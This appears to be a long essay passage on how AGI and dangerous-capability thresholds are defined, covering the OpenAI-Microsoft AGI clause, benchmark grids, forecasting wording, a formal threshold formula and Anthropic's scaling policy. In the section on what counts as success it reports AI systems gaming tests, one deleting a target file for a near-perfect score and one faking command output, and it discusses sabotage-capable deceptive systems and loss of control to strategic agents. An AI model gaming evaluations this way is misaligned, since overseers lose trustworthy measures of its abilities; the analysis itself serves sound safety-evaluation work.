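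In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a much more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with the ability to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profit, but it depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity as well as on the model. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre system with a billion subscribers and nothing from a far more capable one that it gave away. In theory, someone could assess the "ability to generate" profits beforehand, but Microsoft seems very unlikely to have accepted a forecast as proof. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so the test would have protected Microsoft for years however capable the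 models became.

Under new terms with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel's confirmation would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would lapse in 2030 even without it. Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 either way. Using an independent panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what definition the experts would use.

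The panel never had to decide. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that its own licence, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers that the AGI clause has been dropped, and The Decoder reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI are gone too. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies had tried a definition by ability, a financial test and a panel of experts, but they ended up choosing calendar dates and a cap on payments, which leave little room for dispute.

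The old clause might have caused a serious dispute a few months later. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reports that an interviewer had asked him about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company by itself, without requiring that the company survive.

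### Grids and scores

Researchers have tried to make AGI measurable without reference to money. Morris and colleagues, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), review nine earlier definitions, beginning with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. They then replace the single line between AGI and everything else with a grid. One side of the grid is generality: a system is either narrow or able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other is performance:

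| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | better than at least 50% of skilled adults |
| Expert | better than at least 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | better than at least 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

On the grid, a top chess program is superhuman but not close to AGI, because its ability is narrow. The chatbots of 2023 count as general, but only at the "emerging" level.

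One rule in "Levels of AGI" is to judge a system by its potential, not its deployment. A system qualifies if it demonstrably performs the required tasks at a given level, whether or not anyone releases it. Otherwise a legal ban or a cautious company could stop a system from counting as an AGI. The paper uses "potential" more narrowly than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do, to mean what a system can do on tasks rather than what it could do to society, so a tester can observe it.

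Morris and colleagues also expect that a "competent" AGI "may precipitate rapid social change". This prediction is separate from their definition, so evidence could still prove it wrong. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the prediction with approval.

The grid does not include a list of tasks. Its designers called for a "living benchmark" to which researchers would keep adding new tasks, but did not supply one. Assessors would have to choose the tasks and find a sample of skilled adults for each before they could place a system in a row.

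Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They assess ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

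Anyone can run tests like these as soon as a model exists, and the domain scores show where it is weak. The total is less informative, because a model with 90% in every domain gets the same total as one with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory, even though the second would forget each day's work by the next morning. The theory behind the tests also may not carry over to machines. Psychologists group abilities together because people who are good at one tend to be good at others, which is why a short test can predict how someone will do at school or work. AI abilities are not bundled in this way, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns, so the same score might mean something else for a machine. Google DeepMind has since split AGI into its own ten cognitive dimensions, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on the September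 claims.

### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts vary with the definition used, which suggests that these definitions do not all refer to the same thing. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". In July 2026, its forecasters expected the former in August 2028 and the latter in October 2032.

Both questions list tests. For weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The second question has a harder Turing test, a broad exam and a set of programming problems, and it also requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A forecaster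 who thought that AI would soon do all office work but that robotics would take another ten years would therefore give a late date for the second question.

Exact wording can also exclude capable models. To count as weakly general AI, a system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, a rule meant to prevent memorisation. Companies now train their models on much of the internet, where such exams are plentiful, so a model could solve every problem in the exam and still fail to qualify. Assessors can easily agree that it broke the rule, but the rule has little to do with how general the model is.

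The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. For "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, the year was 2047. These dates are about fifteen years or more after the later Metaculus date, even though this definition does not require a robot. Much of the difference is probably due to the requirement that AGI excel in every such occupation, because a single exception, perhaps one where clients insist on experience that no AI has, would mean the definition is not met.

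The comparison is imperfect because different people answered, and they may disagree about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by putting two wordings to the same population of researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the year was 2116. Both wordings included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the 69-year gap is hard to explain by anything but the wording.

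### The case for defining by effect

Convergence Analysis nevertheless prefers an effect definition, for good reasons. It defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This definition assumes nothing about how the system works, so it can include systems that a threshold for human-like general intelligence could miss. Examples are a narrow system that made energy almost free, one that helped a dictatorship defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely, and a set of specialised programs that together did most of the world's work.

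Definitions by effect also describe what people care about. Few people would mind whether a system reached the 50th or the 60th percentile of skilled adults if it changed nothing in their lives. A funder choosing between causes, or a researcher imagining scenarios for the 2030s, can reasonably start with the outcome and ask what could lead to it, since neither has to decide by a given date whether a particular model qualifies.

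Convergence Analysis stresses that transformative AI will not transform society on the day it is developed, but its own definition, like results-based definitions of military revolutions, can be met only once the effects appear. The research organisation Epoch partly avoids this delay by defining transformative AI as AI that would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". A system can meet this condition before it leaves the laboratory, but an assessor would have to predict the effects of wide deployment, which economists disagree about even for existing models.

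Convergence Analysis also argues that the interval between development and transformation may be short, since people adopt technology faster than they used to and capable AI agents might not wait to be adopted. If so, waiting for the effect becomes more dangerous, because little time would remain to act on it. When the group discusses how to recognize transformative AI, it too uses ability, and suggests watching for AI that automates a large fraction of current tasks.

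### Do the definitions pick out the same moment?

The writer Steve Newman has argued that most useful definitions of AGI would be met at nearly the same time. If he is right, much of this dispute is unimportant, and a company could choose whichever definition is easiest to test.

How closely these definitions agree depends on how evenly AI improves. Suppose that human work consists of ten fields, and that AI matches people in each field at some date. A definition that can be satisfied by one decisive field, as in the surveillance breakthrough Karnofsky imagines, could apply as early as the first date. One that requires more than half of all work applies at the sixth date, and one that requires every field, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, applies at the last. If all ten dates fall between year 10 and year 12, the definitions agree to within two years, and Newman is right. If the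 dates are years 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 16 and 25, AGI could arrive in year 1, year 5 or year 25, depending on the definition.

Current systems look more like the uneven case. 吴 lists GPT-6 Astra's results as 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% on operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), 59.3% on complex professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) and 41.4% on a test modelled on office workflows (AutomationBench). These percentages are not on a common scale, and without human scores on the same tests they cannot show in which fields Astra is below human level. But they fit 吴's reading that the model excels where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, and often fails where the process is long and the goal vague, as it is in a good deal of paid work.

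Newman's view could still hold if AI began to speed up its own development, because the remaining fields might then follow in quick succession. It could also hold if "useful" excluded the most and least demanding definitions, though someone would have to give a reason for calling those useless other than their different dates. 吴 also reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people will not find a turning point even in hindsight. In that case, a definition by effect would not identify any moment, but there would still be a date on which a system first passed a test of ability.

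| Definition | What it refers to | When someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | after the transition, and perhaps not conclusively then |
| Karnofsky, description by work | ability to do most jobs of 2016, or work earning over half of wages, at human cost | before the effect, given a fair sample of the work |
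| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | potential for practically irreversible change | before the effect, but only as a prediction |
| Convergence Analysis | irreversible changes that AI causes across society | after the changes |
| Epoch | the change that wide deployment would bring | before the effect, but only as a prediction |
| OpenAI's charter | ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work | before the effect, once someone settles what "most" counts |
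| Reported profit test | ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | in practice, after most of the sales |
| Morris and colleagues | performance and generality compared with skilled adults | before release, given an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | scores in ten cognitive domains | as soon as a model exists |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | four listed tests, one of them with a robot | as soon as someone runs the tests |
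| Forecasting Research Institute | superiority to 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | before the effect, but only after comparisons in every such occupation |

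## The parts of a threshold that leaves its effects open

The definitions of AGI that people could apply in advance all left something for the assessor to supply, such as a list of tasks, a sample of skilled adults or the meaning of "most". Anyone defining a threshold by tasks has to settle these points beforehand by specifying the system, the tasks, a test of success, usually a human comparison, limits on time, money and elicitation, a required success rate, and an allowance for error. The system's effects on the world belong in a separate claim.

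Gekker and colleagues provide a draft threshold to refine. In their example, employees attack the infrastructure they work on, and an official who has to approve the model could set the threshold at code that, 10% of the time, spreads inside the network and does damage, such as by wiping the server it runs on. This is more exact than most thresholds, but two testers could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

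### The system and its tasks

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses "the model" to mean only the trained function that scores possible next pieces of text. It treats the instructions, the method for picking a piece of text from the scores, the content filters and any other surrounding software as background conditions, which testers can vary. Harding and Sharadin regard this division as a convention. Anything that stays the same in every evaluation might as well count as part of the model.

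Suppose a perfect filter blocked all the malicious code a model wrote. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model would keep its general ability to write such code but lack that ability as deployed. A company that fears the theft of its model should therefore test without the filter, while a regulator approving one product might test with it. The same model could cross the company's threshold but not the regulator's. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish "the model can write malware" from "inexperienced programmers can write malware using the model". The second claim may be true even if the first is false, and testing it requires people as well as a model.

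Testers cannot try the code on every network, so they need to define a population of tasks and a way to sample from it. Harding and Sharadin argue that a benchmark cannot define an ability, because its questions always differ from the ones that matter in use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain mostly such reviews. Gekker and colleagues criticize developers for measuring hacking ability with puzzles from a student competition, some of which, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with security.

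Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of networks with old software and 2% of networks with new software. On an even mix, it succeeds 11% of the time and crosses the 10% threshold. If three in four networks have new software, it succeeds 6.5% of the time and stays below the threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. If results were reported by group, the official would see the higher success rate on old networks even when the average was below the threshold.

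### What counts as success

A model that gets 90% of the way through an attack and fails at the last step scores zero if only complete attacks count. Gekker and colleagues think this scoring suits a threshold for models that act alone. If the worry is that a model will help a human attacker, who could complete the attack, scoring each stage makes more sense.

Testers also have to exclude successes that do not come from the ability in question. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to debug a program and was scored on whether its output matched a certain file. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and received an almost perfect score. In a hacking exercise, another model wrote a command and its predicted output, never ran the command, and submitted the right answer, evidently because the exercise had been in its training data.

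Harding and Sharadin propose a way to detect such cases. If someone has told a model to answer 57 whatever the question, it will answer correctly when asked for 23 + 34, but this is no evidence that it can add. The testers should make one change that matters to the task and one that does not. If the model can add, its answer should change when they replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when they write "plus" instead of "+". In the hacking exercise, they could alter the hidden text that the model has to find, and a model reciting from memory would then submit the old text.

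Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test is blunt. It can also be too strict for a safety threshold. Gekker and colleagues note that misleading variable names can make a model much worse at finding flaws in code, but a model confused by such names may still find many flaws in ordinary programs.

Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, testers discard outputs that were not attempts at the task and calculate the success rate from the rest. This makes a large difference when a model refuses requests. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for malicious code, refuses 90, attempts ten and succeeds at eight. It has succeeded at 80% of its attempts, far above the 10% threshold, but at only 8% of requests, which is below it. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker could get after overcoming the refusals. It may still mislead, because ten attempts is a small sample and the model might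 have refused the hardest requests. Testing a version that almost never refuses, as OpenAI does, avoids the problem.

### People as a yardstick

Some thresholds, like whether a server has been wiped, need no comparison with people. But comparing a system with people gives meaning to its level of ability, and Gekker and colleagues suggest setting a threshold relative to what attackers can already do. A phrase such as "high-school level" works only if at least an expert can tell what it means for the ability in question. A threshold based on a human comparison should specify who the people are, what training and tools they have, and how much time they get.

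Some researchers rate how hard hacking challenges are for humans by how long the first team took to solve them. Gekker and colleagues object that this time can exaggerate the difficulty of certain code-breaking challenges, which require a program to try a huge number of keys. A team may find the method quickly and then wait hours for the computer to finish.

Testing under identical conditions is not always fair. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the instructions that suit it best, because the same wording may lower one model's performance more than another's. By the same reasoning, a human expert should have the software she normally uses, even if the model has no use for it.

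### Limits, success rate and error

Testers could keep trying new instructions, tools and training methods indefinitely, so the threshold needs to specify a budget. The budget should cover staff time, computing, money, the number of attempts and any extra training, and it should resemble the resources the feared attacker would have. Harding and Sharadin regard a small amount of extra training as fair evidence about the original model, because if a little is enough to produce the ability, the model probably had it already.

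Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on any network at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes ten attempts on a network then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Another model always succeeds on one network in ten and never on the others. Its success rate across networks is also 10%, but repeated attempts do not raise it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes such cases by defining capability task by task. A task is within a model's capability only if the probability of success, under a fixed computing budget, reaches a stated minimum, so a lucky guess does not count.

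The success rate a threshold should require depends on the consequences of failure. A rate of 10% may be enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but it would be useless for an accountant. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful abilities, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

Finally, the threshold has to allow for chance. A model whose true success rate is 10% will fail all 20 of 20 independent trials about one time in eight, since 0.9<sup>20</sup> is roughly 0.12. Testers need 29 trials to bring that risk below 5%. They should also decide beforehand what to do if the results are unclear. For a dangerous ability, they might treat the model as past the threshold unless the results make it very unlikely that it is.

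### The formula

These parts fit into one line. A system *S* crosses the threshold if

max P(*S* succeeds on *t* using *e*) ≥ *p*,

where *t* is a task drawn at random from the set *T*, and the maximum is over every method of elicitation *e* that costs no more than the budget *b*. In words, a system crosses the threshold if, under the best elicitation within budget *b*, its success rate on tasks drawn from *T* is at least *p*. The test of success determines what "succeeds" means, and the human comparison, if there is one, helps to set that test or *p*. The allowance for error governs how testers estimate the probability from a limited number of trials.

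Harding and Sharadin say that most people who work on AI hold a similar view, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. They consider this incomplete because it counts coincidental successes. The formula has the same weakness unless its definition of "succeeds" excludes them. Otherwise a tester could put the answer in the instructions, and any model that can copy text would cross the threshold.

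Because the threshold depends on a system's best performance under any affordable method, it is easier to show that a system has crossed it than that it hasn't. One method that works is enough to show a crossing. Even if fifty methods fail, another may still work, so poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

Gekker and colleagues ask for thresholds that are convenient to measure and easy to resolve. Choosing *T*, *b* and *p* carefully can meet both requirements, but it cannot establish the threshold's link to the threat, because the formula includes nothing outside the test.

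### The causal claim

The link to the threat needs its own statement. Let *C* mean that people have access to a system past the threshold, let *K* stand for the circumstances, and let *E* be a named effect. The causal claim is

P(*E* | *C*, *K*) ≥ *r*.

A claim about a threshold's effects can take this form: given a system past the threshold and circumstances *K*, the probability of effect *E* is at least *r*. In an invented example for the official, if employees at 100 utilities have a model past the threshold for a year, and the utilities use certified security products but keep no offline backups, there is at least a 5% chance that an attack will cut off a town's power or water for more than a day. Such attacks also happen without AI, so the official needs to know the probability under the same circumstances without the model to tell how much risk the model adds, if any.

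The claim is testable because observers can establish *C* and *E* separately. Testers determine in a laboratory whether the model is past the threshold, and observers later count the outages. Utilities where employees had the model but no outages occurred remain in the record, just as the seven unsuccessful armies remained in the sample once the revolution was defined by adoption. If "dangerous model" had meant a model that causes outages, the lack of outages at those utilities would only have meant that the model was not dangerous.

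Separation also lets people who disagree about *r* agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. An optimist who puts *r* at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% can accept the same test result and say what would change their minds about *r*. If the utilities then install offline backups, *K* changes and the probability of a long outage should fall, but the model doesn't need to be tested again because its capabilities are the same.

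A claim can be testable in principle but hard to test in practice. The claim about utilities allows a 95% chance that a year will pass without a long outage, so one quiet year is very weak evidence against it. About 60 comparable years would have to pass without a long outage before such a run was less than 5% likely under the claim, which is too long to wait. Researchers can still examine the steps in between by running the code on a copy of a utility's network, measuring how often the staff notice, and timing how long it takes to restore service.

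### Choosing a level and defining it

The choice of numbers in a threshold still depends on beliefs about effects. The only reason to set *p* at 10%, and not at 1% or 60%, is a belief about what attackers could do with such a model. This can be raised as an objection, but good practice requires it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this practice, which is to identify the capability level at which misuse could occur, then match it to a measurable score on a set of tasks.

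People can choose a threshold for its likely effects without defining it by them. Legislators limit the alcohol in drivers' blood because drunk drivers cause crashes, but whether a driver has broken that limit depends on their blood alcohol, not on whether they crash. Because the limit is defined without reference to crashes, researchers can count the crashes above and below it and recommend a different one. They couldn't make that comparison if the law banned "enough alcohol to cause a crash".

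One can tell which kind of threshold a company has by asking what it would say if the feared effect never came. A company that chose a level would still say that the model had crossed it, and might raise the threshold for later models, whereas a company that defined the level by its effect would have to say that the model had never crossed it. A company that publishes a score can still end up with a threshold defined by its effect, if it treats the score only as evidence and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by discussing whether misuse "could occur".

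Another objection is that every description of an ability includes a result. "Can write a working program" includes the result that the program works, and even Gekker and colleagues' threshold requires that the code "causes damage".

The damage in that threshold, however, can be to a server that the testers set up to be damaged. They can define damage beforehand and repeat the trial on a fresh server, and the result doesn't depend on anyone outside the test. A consequence in society depends on people the testers do not control, such as the employee who decides whether to attack, the colleague who notices, and the manager who paid for backups. A task-defined threshold may refer to damage within a test but not to consequences in society.

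A test result is harder to separate from an effect in the world when the test involves other people's reactions. Harding and Sharadin use the example of CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, and the claim that it can deceive humans. Each success gives a real person a false belief, which is already a small effect in the world. It still counts as a test result if the players come from a described group and the game has fixed rules. A claim that a system can deceive "the public" has no described group or fixed rules, so it could be checked only by releasing the system to the public.

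A threshold also becomes less precise when its task depends on defences that keep changing. Code that evades standard security products this year may be caught by next year's. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing against specific products that meet the required certification and that utilities use now or will install within a year. Naming the products keeps the threshold fixed, but someone has to revise it when the products go out of date.

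### Replacing "decisive advantage"

The vocabulary of military revolutions has carried over into writing about AI, where "decisive advantage" has much the same fault. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use the phrase repeatedly without defining it, though their argument about striking first depends on it. They argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI programme if AI improves gradually, but is more tempted to strike first if the rival may suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If an advantage is decisive only once it has decided something, the weaker country can't tell whether it faces one until it is too late to act.

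The same paper describes a measure that could form the basis of a better threshold. This measure, the planning horizon, is how many successive decisions ahead a system can reliably evaluate consequences, with realistic limits on time and computing and with imperfect information. The better-known time horizon is measured in hours of human work instead. The paper links the planning horizon to traps, which are moves that look attractive at first and turn out badly only after a certain number of further decisions. For example, a commander might shorten a supply route by moving everything through one port, and discover many decisions later that the enemy can close it.

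To turn this into a task-defined threshold, testers could build simulated supply problems with hidden traps of known depth and ask each system which plans will go wrong. They might allow an hour of computing and make one report in ten false. The figures below are invented.

| Depth of trap, in decisions | System A foresees it | System B foresees it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 92% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
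| 12 | 83% | 44% |
| 16 | 52% | 15% |

If "reliably" means at least 80% of the time, A has a planning horizon of 12 decisions and B has one of 8, as far as we can tell from these depths. Only A has crossed a threshold of 12 decisions, and anyone with the simulations can check this before a war.

The causal claim is separate. Pruet and colleagues write that when the gap in planning depth spans the depth of a trap, "one side can set traps the other cannot avoid." A falsifiable version might be that if one side uses a system with a horizon of at least 12, the other side's horizon is no more than eight, and the conflict offers traps 12 decisions deep, then at least half of the traps the first side sets will catch the other. War games could test this.

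"Cannot avoid" is probably too strong. System B foresees 44% of the traps at depth 12, and a cautious commander may avoid others without foreseeing them, by distrusting attractive offers. Recognising a trap in a plan is also a different skill from building one that a particular enemy will walk into. But a weaker claim is enough. Pruet and colleagues point out that a trap can be worth setting if it gains a lot when it works and loses only a moderate amount when the opponent declines it. Suppose a trap gains 10 or loses 2, and an opponent who does not foresee it always falls in. Against B, the average gain is 0.56 × 10 − 0.44 × 2, or about 4.7. Against an opponent as good as A, it is 0.17 × 10 − 0.83 × 2, or 0.04.

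Pruet and colleagues also expect sudden jumps in what a side can do as its planning depth passes the typical depth of traps. That prediction depends on traps having a typical depth. If most are between 10 and 12 decisions deep, a small improvement in planning will bring many of them within reach at once, but if they are spread evenly from 2 to 40, each additional decision of planning depth will add only a few. The paper has no data on which is closer to the truth, and researchers could look for some in past campaigns and war games.

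A side that sets better traps would not necessarily win a war, because the outcome depends on the size of its forces, on geography, and on whether its commanders follow the system's advice. Saying that the system would lead to victory makes a second causal claim, and it is fair to call the system "decisive" only if the evidence supports that claim.

### Strategically superhuman agents

The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* addresses a harder case, a milestone for the point at which humanity could lose control to AI. AGI seems the wrong milestone because an AI would not need every human skill. For example, an AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube could pay or persuade a person to do it. The essay proposes watching for "strategically superhuman AI agents", which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting and persuading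 people and groups, building coalitions, and making plans and acquiring resources over several years.

The essay seems to define a threshold of ability and make a separate causal claim about it. It predicts that existential risks from AI will not arise before strategically human-level agents exist, and will probably arise soon after. A catastrophe caused by a strategically weak system would refute the first prediction, and a long safe period after strategically strong systems appear would count against the second.

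The word "real-world" undermines this separation. A commenter imagined a small agent on a laptop with little money, and doubted that humanity would have lost on the day someone built it. The author replied that strategic action depends on context, so such an agent qualifies only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. On this reading, the same program would cross the threshold when someone gave it ten billion dollars and drop back below it when it lost access to the money. This makes money and access part of the ability, although they are circumstances and belong in *K*.

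The human side of the comparison also changes over time. Another commenter noted that people with good AI tools will become better strategists, so AI might grow arbitrarily powerful without ever passing them. The author accepted that the standard would change but expected AI agents to be able to copy most of the improvements. Even so, a threshold that depends on the best human groups of the day needs new measurements whenever those groups get better tools.

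The essay also settles part of its question by definition. Its author would consider humanity to have lost on the day somebody creates such an agent without either making its goals compatible with human interests or enforcing limits on its capabilities. Under that definition, no evidence could show that an agent created this way did not cause the loss. But the prediction that people would afterwards be "more like pawns than players" is a causal claim, since they might keep their influence.

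The author concedes that the concept is as vague as other milestones and hopes to make it more precise. One way would be to run simulated contests between agents and teams of human experts over markets, alliances and negotiations, with each contest lasting at least a simulated year. Both sides would start with the same money and information, and the human teams could use AI tools available on a fixed date, much as Karnofsky fixed his list of jobs at 2016. An agent would cross the threshold if it won at least half of its contests against the best teams. The agent's money outside the simulation, its goals and who can switch it off would move into *K*, and a lasting human loss of influence would be *E*.

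This version gives up direct evidence of real-world success, which the author cares about. Skill in a simulated market may not carry over to a real one, where opponents can change the rules or call the police, and that doubt would become part of the causal claim. The alternative is to judge agents by how much power they gain over several years, but the loss of control that the threshold was meant to warn about might already have happened by the time an agent qualified.

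## Dangerous-capability thresholds in company policies and law

Most thresholds that companies and legislators now use describe both what a model can do and what would happen as a result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with several thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European Union relies mainly on training compute, while California and New York also define the harm they want to prevent.

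### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower one (CB-1) if it has "the ability to significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

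"Ability" refers to what the system can do when someone uses it, and "catastrophic damages" refers to a potential effect. "Significantly" doesn't specify a size. Suppose that, of 1,000 such people trying for a year, two would succeed without the model and six with it. The model triples the success rate but raises it by only 0.4 percentage points. Another model might leave the number of successes at two but cut the time they need from twelve months to five. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether either model helps "significantly".

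Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gave assessors more guidance. It compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. Anthropic fixed the baseline at 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were adding. If the baseline had included the previous year's models, each new model might have seemed to add little, even if the models together gave attackers a lot of help. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure where to put the cut-off, so it kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 does not repeat the comparison for CB-1.

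The higher threshold, CB-2, is much more exact. A system crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, this team could do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it. With only the best AI models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

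CB-2 still makes a causal assumption, that scarce expertise is the main barrier to an attack. If laboratory equipment is harder to get than knowledge, a model could replace the specialist without making an attack much more likely. Nobody can safely test the whole process, so testers have to use proxy tasks.

### What follows from crossing

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to put safeguards in place for each threshold. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not. It argues that if one company pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

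Anthropic still promises to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated research and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Measuring the model is therefore no longer enough to determine what Anthropic has to do, which also depends on its rivals.

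Anthropic has also loosened how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024 it stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change makes it harder to agree on the result, and Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 of its policy that people may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

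One of the thresholds in version 3.4 depends partly on how people use a system. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. The systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A company could cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more access. Access is not an ability, but it is easy to check, and Anthropic openly calls its list one of "capability or usage" thresholds.

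### Thresholds that name a rate of progress

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research. The first condition concerns the models' ability, while the second concerns an effect, since the rate of progress depends on how researchers use the models, how many researchers there are, and how much computing power they have.

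The acceleration has to reach "double the rate of progress", meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Because growth compounds, this requires squaring the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined growth factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Double the rate of progress would then be a factor of 9<sup>2</sup> = 81 in a year.

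Anthropic had put a number on this in version 2.2. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2 times a year, algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient, and improvements made after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35, and 35<sup>2</sup> is roughly 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threshold is sensitive to the factor of 3, which was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have given about 550, less than half of 1,200.

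In version 3.4, the rate of progress must be at least double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index once rose by 10 points a year without AI, would now rise by only 5 without it, and still rises by 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold requires 20. Anthropic confirmed in July 2026 that it would not count such a case, because the trend might simply continue. It wants to identify the start of a process in which AI makes AI development ever faster, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two equally capable research systems could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if other sources of progress had slowed in one case but not in the other.

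An assessor must also find it plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power. Unlike a threshold defined by tasks, this one therefore requires assessors to judge what caused the doubling before they can tell whether the company has crossed it.

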